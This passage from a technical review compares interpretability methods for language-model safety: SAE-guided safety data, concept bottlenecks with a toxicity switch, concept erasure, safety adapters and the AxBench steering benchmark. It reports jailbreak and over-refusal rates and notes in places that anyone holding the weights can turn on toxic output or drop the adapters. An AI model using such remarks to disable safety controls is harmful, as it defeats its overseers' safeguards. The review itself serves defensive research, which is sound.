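| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 51.94 | 76.58 | 79.00 |
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 53.05 | 76.25 | 73.71 |
| 40,000 ordinary | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% | 47.50 | 76.08 | 76.12 |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 48.06 | 76.34 | 82.56 |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% | 48.98 | 76.08 | 74.45 |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 53.23 | 76.58 | 77.03 |

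With 8,000 safety examples, half of them feature-driven, the model came within one point of the accuracy that 120,000 ordinary examples gave. The team describes this as better safety, but the accuracy score is simply

100 − (successful harmful prompts + refused harmless prompts)/2.

Compared with untargeted synthetic data, the feature-driven data cut needless refusals by 15.5 points but raised the success rate of harmful prompts by 4 points. Its higher overall score therefore comes entirely from fewer needless refusals, and that score treats the two errors as equally bad. The untargeted data is the better choice for anyone who considers a harmful answer more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal.

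The safety percentages move in steps of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. If so, chance could easily explain the 4 extra points of harmful answers, but not the drop in refusals. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. With ordinary data alone, needless refusals rose from 34.5% to 43.0% and then fell to 21.5% as the amount of data grew, a larger swing than the gain from features. The team got nearly the same result when it repeated the synthesis with Gemini 3 Flash as the writer, which is the best evidence that the gain did not come from a lucky training run.

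The feature-driven mix preserved general ability better than the untargeted one, scoring higher on instruction following and mathematics and about the same on MMLU. Its mathematics score was 2 points lower than that of the model trained without safety data, a far smaller loss than O'Brien and colleagues caused by steering Phi-3. The team didn't test over-refusal on prompts from outside WildJailbreak, such as those in XSTest, so the drop in refusals may partly reflect the similarity between the training and test data.

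### Better features or more varied data

Examples written for thousands of features will also cover many topics, so the benefit could come from variety alone. To examine this more closely, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify requests as toxic or safe. They found 214 toxicity features that fired in a larger reference collection but not in their starting data. For each feature, a generator wrote a few candidate examples, and the SAE identified one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly. The generator then used this pair as a model for further examples, of which the researchers kept 200.

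On ToxicChat, where 7.33% of the messages are toxic, the classifier trained on feature-driven examples reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 62.6%. Guessing would score about 7%. Classifiers trained on the same number of examples written in seven other ways scored between 44.2% and 58.8%. The 3.8-point lead over the best of these is small, since the results varied by about 4 points in either direction.

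The number of examples mattered less than the number of features they covered. When the researchers trained only the classifier's final layer, the score was 45.6% with examples for 30% of the missing features and 49.1% with examples for all of them. The score also rose with coverage when the total was fixed at 200 examples. But examples spread over more features also cover more topics, so the increase could be due to the variety of topics rather than the features themselves.

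Another result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the variety of the training data. When Li and colleagues built training data for Qwen2 7B, Llama's features gave results 1.6 to 5.1 points better than Qwen's own. The features seem more likely to serve as a checklist of topics than to fill gaps in Qwen's representations, because Qwen's own features should be the better guide to those gaps. Llama's SAE seems to have provided a better checklist.

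A good control would be to ask a language model for a list of 214 kinds of toxic request and write the same number of examples from that list. The study's closest comparison replaces features with clusters of raw activations, and Li and colleagues report that features guided the synthesis better. But their formal argument for this is circular because it defines coverage as the share of SAE features activated, which makes clusters worse by definition.

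The checklist depends on accurate feature descriptions. Two people checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had judged relevant to toxicity. They confirmed 84%, rejected 5%, and were unsure about the rest. One feature on the list fires on requests for help cheating in exams, which are dishonest but not toxic in their wording. When the researchers replaced 20% of the descriptions with descriptions of random features, the score fell from 62.6% to 58.9%, level with the best rival method.

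### Features inside the training process

An engineer can also build features into the training loss. The Qwen Team did this to stop models from slipping into another language in the middle of an answer. They added a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

L = L_SFT + λ Σ ReLU(f_s − α).

Here f_s is the raw strength of a feature for the unwanted language, before the SAE sets weak features to zero, and α is the feature's average strength in the language of the text. The penalty therefore applies only when the feature is unusually strong. The finished model runs without the SAE or any other added component. The penalty reduced the share of answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.96% to 0.66% on Qwen3-8B.

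The Qwen Team decided against such a penalty for endless repetition because the features involved also fired when a user had asked the model to repeat something. Instead, they steered the model into repeating itself and added one repetitive answer to each group of answers during reinforcement learning, so that the model would learn from the reward to avoid repetition. Toxicity raises the same problem, since a feature for slurs can fire on a text that explains why slurs hurt. Steering could supply toxic answers as the rejected half of DPO pairs, where damage to fluency would matter less. The team did not try either approach on toxicity.

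### Choosing a dictionary and listing its safety features

Data synthesis works only if the SAE has features for the relevant dangers and someone has described them correctly. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for an efficient way to tell which SAE will have the most of these features. They trained six SAEs at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with 20,480 features.

To compare them, they had a language model rewrite queries so that one safety concept disappeared and everything else stayed as similar as possible. In one pair, the description of a shooting game changes from "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces". They made 10,000 such pairs about politics, pornography, violence and terror. For each feature, they then calculated

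freq = share of pairs in which the feature fires on the original but not on the rewrite.

The forecast is the number of features with a freq above 0.25. The last column of the table gives the number of safety features the researchers found after the full, expensive analysis.

| SAE reads from | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features found |
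|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

The SAE that reconstructed activations best had no usable safety features, so choosing among the six SAEs by reconstruction error alone would have selected the worst one for safety work. That SAE was hardly sparse, with 2,000 features active on every token. The ordinary SAE in the SCAR experiments was about as dense, which may partly explain why its best toxicity feature was so poor.

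The forecast ranked the six SAEs in nearly the same order as the final count, partly because the researchers also used rewritten pairs to shortlist features for the full analysis. To be shortlisted, a feature had to fire on at least 20% of the queries about some concept, and at least three quarters of its activations had to be on originals rather than rewrites. The 20% threshold is low enough to include narrow features that respond to only one part of a category.

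A reasoning model then read examples of each shortlisted feature at different strengths and wrote a description. To check a description, Weng and colleagues had another model use it to predict where the feature would fire, and correlated the predictions with the actual activations. Descriptions by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. Predicting the activation at every token requires the model to generate a lot of text, so the researchers split each text into segments and asked only whether the feature would fire in each. This reduced the model's output by about 55%, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method.

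The final inventory lists 2,059 features with descriptions. With a correlation of 0.33, a typical description accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity, so the entries are rough guides. The researchers count a description as interpretable if it scores above 0.2. They did not use the inventory to filter prompts, steer the model or write training data, so its value for these tasks is unknown.

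In one case, three features responded when researchers asked the model about the addresses of pornographic websites. Two of them also fired on invented addresses that only looked pornographic, while the third mostly did not. The first two had picked up the form of the address, and the third seems to reflect knowledge of the actual sites. The descriptions of all three mention adult content, so a filter that selects features by description alone could easily include the wrong ones.

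Another case compared a request related to child sexual abuse in English and in Hindi. In English, features for single words fired in the early layers and features for sexual exploitation fired in later ones, and the model refused. In Hindi, the later features were weak or absent, and the model did not refuse. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model did not understand the concepts in Hindi. A few prompts are weak evidence for this, since the model may represent the same concepts in Hindi through features missing from the inventory. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* takes the opposite position in its title. Either way, a filter like Qwen's cannot flag harmful text in a language where its features do not fire, and training examples chosen by those features will leave the same gap.

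## Separating safety from the rest of the model

A sparse autoencoder describes a finished model, and the quality of that description doesn't affect how the model works. Even G-SAE's reserved toxicity unit is outside the model's own computation. Some researchers instead build the separation into the network, so that the network's output depends on it. Concept bottleneck language models separate concepts by passing predictions partly through named units. Disentangled Safety Adapters separate parameters, using one set of weights to generate answers and another to handle safety, but the concepts inside the network stay as mixed as before.

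### Units with names

A concept bottleneck is a layer just before the output in which each unit stands for one concept that a person has chosen. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added such layers to existing models, first to classify texts and then to write them.

For classification, ChatGPT suggested a few hundred concepts per task, and a similarity measure scored how well each concept fitted each text. Each unit learned to reproduce the scores for one concept, and the prediction is a weighted sum of only these units. A person can therefore see which concepts contributed to a prediction and delete any of them. When the researchers deleted the unit "Overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews, its prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model found a complaint about price in 79% of them.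 An engineer could delete "mentions a religion" from a toxicity filter in the same way.

However, a unit's name doesn't describe exactly what the unit detects. Before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero on every text outside the class for which ChatGPT had suggested it. A positive review that complains about the price therefore scores zero for "Overpriced", and the unit learns partly to detect negative reviews. This step raised accuracy by about 3.5% on average, to roughly the level of ordinary fine-tuning. If ChatGPT had listed religion as a sign of toxic text, the same step would train the filter as if harmless texts never mentioned religion.

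### Why the unnamed units must not know the concept

Writing text takes far more than a few named concepts, so the version for generation has a parallel layer of unnamed units. Let c hold the strengths of the named units and u those of the unnamed ones. The scores for the next token, known as logits, are then

logits = A c + B u + b.

If u also carries a concept, the final layer can predict words without using the named unit. Suppose that "goal" should score 4 points higher in sports articles than in others, and that a named unit and an unnamed one are both 1 for sport and 0 otherwise. Any weights w for the named unit and v for the unnamed one predict equally well as long as w + v = 4. Training penalizes large weights in A but not in B, so it favours w = 0 and v = 4. The named unit still detects sport perfectly, but setting it to 100 has no effect on the output.

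Sun and colleagues prevent this with an adversary, a small linear classifier that tries to guess the concept from u. Training improves the classifier's guesses and at the same time changes the parallel layer to make them useless. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the classifier gives to the concepts, the parallel layer minimizes

p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …

With four concepts, this sum is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each concept a probability of 0.25. Once u contains no information about the topic, the final layer can get that information only from the sport unit, so w has to be 4.

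To test steering, the researchers set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, then generated 100 tokens from a converted Llama 3 8B without a prompt. They used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. The tasks covered sentiment in film reviews (SST2) and Yelp reviews, four news topics, and 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry.

| | Film reviews | Yelp | News | Encyclopedia |
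|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Steering success, no adversary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Steering success, with adversary | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Perplexity, no adversary | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, with adversary | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

On the encyclopedia entries, the named units detected the right concept about 99% of the time with or without the adversary, but steering success was 0.76 with it and 0.21 without it. As with the attention heads in *CausalDetox*, units that detected a concept well did not necessarily influence the text.

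The bottleneck makes the text less fluent on three of the four tasks, and perplexity on Yelp roughly doubles. Most of that increase occurs even without the adversary. Sun and colleagues consider the differences harmless because garbled text reaches a perplexity of around 500. But a bottleneck version of the larger Llama 2 13B had higher perplexity on all four tasks than the same model with ordinary fine-tuning, and on film reviews it rose from 31 to 79.

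### A chatbot with a switch for toxicity

For their safety test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the answer is harmless or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate on the test set, and steering the answer succeeded 91.4% of the time.

An almost perfect score may mean that the task was too easy. The training data combined two collections, ToxicDPOqa and ToxicChat. If most of the harmful requests came from one and most of the harmless requests from the other, the units could have learned to recognize the collection instead of harmfulness. The researchers report no scores on other collections or for a probe. On the four tasks in the table, an ordinary fine-tuned Llama classified texts about as accurately as the named units did, so the bottleneck probably does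 not improve detection.

The design adds a readable link between a unit and the words that the unit makes more likely, but only for concepts that someone has labelled. A single unit for "harmful request" gives an engineer no more information than a probe's score does. If it fires on a medical question, the engineer has no separate units for insult and anatomy to help explain the mistake. The design also needs toxic answers for training and produces a labelled switch for toxic output, which anyone with the weights can turn on.

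### Traces that a linear classifier misses

The adversary is linear, so its failure to detect a concept does not prove that the parallel layer no longer encodes it. Suppose two unnamed units are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for toxic text and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for harmless text, each equally often. Both kinds of text average (0, 0), so a linear classifier can only guess, but the product of the two numbers is always 1 for toxic text and −1 for harmless text. Such traces matter less for steering, because the final layer is also linear and cannot use them to raise the average score of toxic words. They matter more if the purpose is to remove the concept from the model altogether.

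Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, go after these traces as well. They train an encoder e, which turns an activation h into a code, and a decoder d, which rebuilds h from the code plus the concept's label y. The loss is

L = ‖h − d(e(h), y)‖² + λ · dependence(e(h), y).

The second term is a statistical measure that, given unlimited data, is zero only if the code and the label are fully independent. The first term keeps everything else in the code, because the decoder could not rebuild h without it. To detoxify, the method decodes each activation twice, once with each label, and adds the difference:

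h′ = h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)].

On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the new method lowered the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.163 to 0.074 at β = 1, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Plain dense steering that kept the text about as close to the prompt's topic reached a toxicity of 0.076, with a perplexity of 4.03. At the strongest setting, the new method produced less toxic text than dense steering (0.018 against 0.029), but the text was slightly less fluent. The improvement is small for a method that requires training two networks.

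The method's guarantee assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Toxicity labels break this assumption if, as in the earlier example, a dialect is more common in the toxic texts than in the clean ones. The dialect then carries information about the label, so a code that contains no information about the label must lose some information about the dialect. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no code can then erase the concept completely and preserve everything else. Their simulation suggests that a weak dependence does little damage.

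### Bottlenecks with more concepts

Setting one unit to 100 works in Sun's design, but more detailed bottlenecks are harder to control. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) built models that control several attributes of a review at once, such as its sentiment and tense. The models represent each attribute with 32 numbers, so an engineer who wants a positive review must find suitable values. The obvious way to find them is to adjust the numbers until the model's built-in classifiers detect the desired attributes.

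With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, this satisfied the classifiers, but the text had the right attributes only 41.5% of the time, which is about chance. The values were far from any that real texts produce, and the generator had never learned to handle them. Accuracy rose to 81.7% with the average values of real texts that had the desired attributes. O'Brien's team may have had a similar problem when they held a refusal feature at a high value on every token.

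In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter model with named concepts built in during training. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs within the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. People labelled some of its concepts, and the model learned others on its own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes steering the model by adding a concept's direction to the activations at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Ordinary steering works the same way, but here the direction is one of the model's own parameters, so it doesn't have to be estimated after training.

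A critic objects in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even though the labelled concepts don't affect its decisions. Sun's models without the adversary came close to this. Successful steering only partly answers the objection, because the rule pushes activations in layers before the bottleneck, and the extra signal might reach the output either through the named concepts or around them.

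Guide Labs' first safety test appears in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). On harmful prompts from WildGuard, the unaltered model gave harmful answers 80% of the time. That fell to 29% when the team suppressed the concepts behind the harmful answers or imposed the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Guide Labs reports that this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

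### An adapter that reads activations

A separate guardrail model is expensive to run, and safety fine-tuning changes weights that every answer depends on. To avoid both problems, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, add a small network, called an adapter, that runs beside the base model and reads its activations without changing them. They treat a linear probe as the simplest kind of adapter, and the production probes at Google and Anthropic also reuse activations.

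Their best classifier is a ladder adapter, a miniature of the base model with internal vectors one sixteenth as long. At every layer, it takes in the base model's activations. They compared it with a stand-alone guardrail of the same size, a full-size copy of the base model fine-tuned as a guardrail, and the base model itself when asked whether the text was harmful. Each cell gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Mistral-7B.

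| | Hateful statements | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | False summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stand-alone guardrail | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Base model with a written question | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.62 |
| Ladder adapter | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
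| Full-size guardrail | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

The ladder adapter and the small guardrail have nearly the same architecture, so the difference in their scores mostly shows how much the base model's activations help. Krishna and colleagues report gains of up to 53%, the rise from 0.59 to 0.90 on false summaries. The gains in the table for hateful or unsafe text are much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.06.

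A linear probe gets some of this benefit with almost no computation. On hateful and unsafe text, it scores 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the ladder adapter on Qwen and 0.02 to 0.08 lower on Mistral. The smallest gaps may not be meaningful, since the test of hateful statements has only 452 examples and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones.

The ladder adapter adds less than 1% to the number of operations and about 5% to the running time, whereas a full-size guardrail doubles the operations. A company that would otherwise run a second model on every conversation could use the adapter to save a lot of computation with a small loss of accuracy. On Qwen, there was no loss.

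### An adapter that changes the answer

A second kind of adapter produces its own logits, which the system mixes with those of the base model:

probabilities = softmax[λ · logits(base) + (1 − λ) · logits(adapter)].

The softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the only possible first words are "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model scores them 3 and 1, and the adapter scores them 0 and 4. At λ = 1 the system uses only the base model, and "Sorry" has a probability of 12%. At λ = 0.5 the mixed scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 73%. At λ = 0 it is 98%. A developer can change λ for each request without retraining.

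In the targeted version, a ladder adapter first classifies the request. If the request is classified as safe, λ is 1 and only the base model generates the answer. Otherwise λ is lower, and it is 0 in the results below. The base model was Zephyr-7B, which had received no explicit safety training. The researchers trained both the answer adapters and a conventional LoRA version with DPO on the same human preference data, which makes the comparison with weight training fairer than most. The comparison does not cover SFT on refusals.

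One answer adapter is a modified ladder, and the other is a fine-tuned copy of the base model's last two layers. MT-Bench measures conversation and instruction following. StrongREJECT measures how useful the answers to harmful prompts would be to the person asking, so lower scores indicate a safer model.

| | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Zephyr | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% |
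| DPO through LoRA | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Copied layers, targeted | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Ladder adapter, targeted | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% |

The targeted adapters kept more of the model's general ability than LoRA did, and the ladder adapter also matched or beat LoRA on safety. These advantages came mainly from the classifier. Without it, the copied layers kept 92% of the MT-Bench score, hardly more than LoRA's 90%, and lowered the StrongREJECT score by 86% instead of 93%. Putting safety in separate weights does little to preserve the quality of ordinary answers if those weights act on every request.

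A developer could also switch LoRA on only for flagged requests, but the experiments don't include this comparison. It would probably preserve ordinary answers as well as the adapters do. However, LoRA changes the activations in every layer it modifies, so the model would have to process each flagged prompt a second time, while the adapters reuse the activations already computed. The adapters' main advantage over a LoRA with the same classifier would therefore be that they need less computation.

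Some of the ladder adapter's apparent safety may come from bad writing. StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless answers as well as to refusals, and this adapter wrote poorly when it had to work without the base model's logits, as it does here on flagged requests. The classifier also flags some harmless requests. MMLU accuracy drops by 2.5 points, and since unflagged questions get exactly the base model's answer, the classifier must have flagged at least one exam question in 40. The evaluation includes no test of over-refusal such as XSTest.

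Like a detachable LoRA, the adapters are reversible, and setting λ to 1 restores the model's original output exactly. A safety team can respond to a new kind of attack by replacing the classifier, without retraining the base model or rechecking its ordinary answers. Retraining the base model, however, would mean retraining the adapters too, because the activations they were trained on would change. As with steering, anyone who has the weights can leave the adapters out.

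The adapters do not make safety decisions easier to interpret. If the classifier flags a harmless medical question, engineers can retrain it on more medical examples, but they cannot look up which concept triggered the flag. A classifier with named units could show the concept responsible and still run alongside the base model, but Krishna and colleagues tested only adapters with unnamed units.

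## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning on one benchmark

Krishna and colleagues trained their adapters and the LoRA on the same preference data, but most of the studies so far used their own prompts and scores, so their results can't be ranked against each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, ICML 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning, difference vectors, probes and SAEs on the same test. It mostly uses everyday concepts, such as apple trees or error messages in computer code.

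### How AxBench makes its concepts and texts

The benchmark draws its concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of SAE features. It uses 500 descriptions for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Every concept therefore has a feature that supposedly represents it, which ought to favour SAEs.

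For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers to ordinary instructions, all of which include the concept. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions. The detection test also includes harder negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

In the detection test, each method scores every token of a text. A probe or difference vector uses the dot product of its direction with the token's activation, and an SAE uses the strength of the concept's feature. The token scores are then combined into one score per text, which the paper describes as taking the maximum in one place and the average in another. The text scores give an AUROC for each concept.

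### How it scores a steered answer

To test steering, Gemma answers ten everyday requests per concept while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any part is zero.

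Two outputs that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) obtained on this test in *Steering LLMs?* show the effect. They amplified a feature for alcohol and asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French. Gemma answered correctly and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a combined score of 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. They then amplified a feature for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and Gemma recommended sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 points for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its combined score is 0, although an ordinary average would be 1.

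Low averages on AxBench therefore mostly reflect how many answers score 0. For example, a method would average 0.165 if 11% of its answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

Steering methods get some help from having their strength tuned for each concept. The researchers try 14 strengths, pick the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to adjust. In the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

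### Prompting first, sparse autoencoders far behind

Each cell in the table gives the result for the earlier layer, then the later one. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains small changes to the activations instead of the weights.

| | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.910 / 0.921 | 0.940 / 0.943 | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 |
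| LoReFT | – | – | 0.701 / 0.722 | 0.777 / 0.764 |
| Full SFT | – | – | 0.637 / 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.637 / 0.641 | 0.602 / 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 / 0.965 | 0.966 / 0.869 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.630 / 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.948 / 0.946 | 0.955 / 0.921 | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.322 / 0.158 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.735 / 0.755 | 0.631 / 0.659 | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.191 / 0.140 |
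| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.924 / 0.911 | 0.924 / 0.907 | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.186 / 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 / 0.946 | 0.933 / 0.942 | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.099 |

Prompting steered best overall, and its lead was largest on the 9B model, which follows instructions better. Fine-tuning came next, although full SFT covered only 20 concepts. SAEs did worse than difference in means at every layer. Holding the feature at a fixed value, as O'Brien and colleagues did for refusals, lowered the SAE's average score from 0.165 to 0.088.

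The detection scores are weaker evidence about the models' representations than they seem. A classifier that only counts words, without looking inside Gemma, reached an average AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone is usually enough to identify the concept. The SAE's average of 0.695 is very poor by comparison. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which favour single words and miss more abstract concepts. When they ignored the descriptions and took the feature that best separated the training texts, detection rose to 0.917. So the dictionary usually did contain a feature that could detect the concept, but under a different description.

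This better choice of feature did not help steering at all. The average went from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

The linear probe has the same problem in a more extreme form, with an average of 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering. The two-direction example suggests one reason. With insult at a = (1, 0) and anatomy at b = (0.6, 0.8), the best insult detector was v = (1, −0.75), because it ignores anatomy. In terms of the two concepts,

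v = 1.56a − 0.94b.

Adding v to an activation therefore adds insult and subtracts anatomy, even when the text doesn't mention anatomy. A detector's direction has to cancel features that could cause errors, and steering with that direction applies the same cancellations to the model's activations. SAEs avoid this by using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer. In the example, the decoder's column is a, which doesn't subtract anatomy.

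Clean columns can still fail. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which record what the model has just read, from output features, which change what it writes next. To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's decoder column by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores, and list the 20 tokens it favours most. Then they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of these tokens. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the rise in

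(1 − r/V) × p.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma fired reliably on the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it at moderate strengths never made the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair, although the tokens that activated it were not words for hair. Features with both high input and high output scores are rare. Input features, which fire on a concept, dominate the first half of the network, while output features, which make the model write about a concept, dominate the last third. Searching for features that fire on a concept therefore tends to find ones that steer poorly.

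ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction w to both detect and steer a concept. It measures the concept as ReLU(h·w), adds w to the activations in proportion to the strongest readings, and adjusts w to make the steered model likely to produce the example answers. It detects concepts about as well as a probe and steers more than five times as well. It needs no dictionary, only the 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

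### Choosing features for their effect

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on the 9B model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. SAEs then scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, much closer to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580. Some of this improvement must have come from other differences in the set-up, especially at layer 31, because their SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original test. The filter also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts.

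Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, replaced the descriptions as well. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and used the tags that the posts' authors had chosen, such as "baseball", as labels. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature fires predicts whether a post has the tag. Their measure is an F1 score adjusted to treat every tag as if it applied to one post in 1,000:

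F1 = 2T / (2T + 999F + 1 − T),

where T is the share of tagged posts that the feature flags and F the share of other posts. A feature that flags 90% of tagged posts and 1% of the others gets 0.15, while one that flags 60% and 0.1% gets 0.46. The measure thus strongly favours features that rarely fire on anything else. The researchers suggest that this suits tags because people often leave out a secondary topic but seldom add an irrelevant one.

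They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several forums, steering the 9B model with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Steering still scored lower than prompting, although the paper's full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Choosing better features seems to have mattered. The concept score, the only part of the rating that depends on the label, was close to prompting's. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests strict matching to tags already finds many features that affect the output.

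### Whether the rematch was fair

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper, which measured it on other concepts, and did not train a LoRA on the new ones. They did rerun prompting, and its score also rose, possibly because "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical Neuronpedia description. LoRA's score might have risen as well. It also depends heavily on the protocol. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a LoRA scored 0.914 on the 2B model with AxBench's concepts, compared with about 0.64 originally, though with shorter answers and different instructions.

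AxBench gives every method a list of concepts and measures how well it steers towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead test the 50 labels that the SAE matches best. This is a reasonable way to find out whether features do what their labels suggest, but an engineer who needs to control toxicity must steer that concept even if the SAE has better features for others.

The AxBench paper describes choosing a separate steering strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features. The new test therefore changed this step less than their paper suggests, but it did use 15 instructions at a time, instead of 5, to choose each strength.

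GPT-4o-mini's judgments added some noise. For instance, it gave no concept points to an answer that was in Spanish because of steering with a feature for Spain. In a small trial, students rated some aspects of the answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but showed no clear bias towards any method. The approach also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

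### Choosing features by success at a task

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) needs no descriptions or tags. It has the model attempt a task many times and correlates each feature's activation during the answer with whether the answer succeeds. The main version takes the most strongly correlated feature from each layer and sets the steering strength to that feature's average activation on successful answers, which keeps steering within the feature's normal range. Another version tests the features one by one and keeps only those that improve results on separate validation questions.

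To measure side effects, the researchers count the answers that changed and calculate

side-effect ratio = answers that became wrong / all answers that changed.

On MMLU, steering with CorrSteer raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 52.2% to 55.5%, and fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples raised it to 55.8%. Steering corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, so 21% of these changes were for the worse. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, so 41% were for the worse. The net gains were nearly the same, at 515 answers for steering and 508 for fine-tuning, but steering changed far fewer answers.

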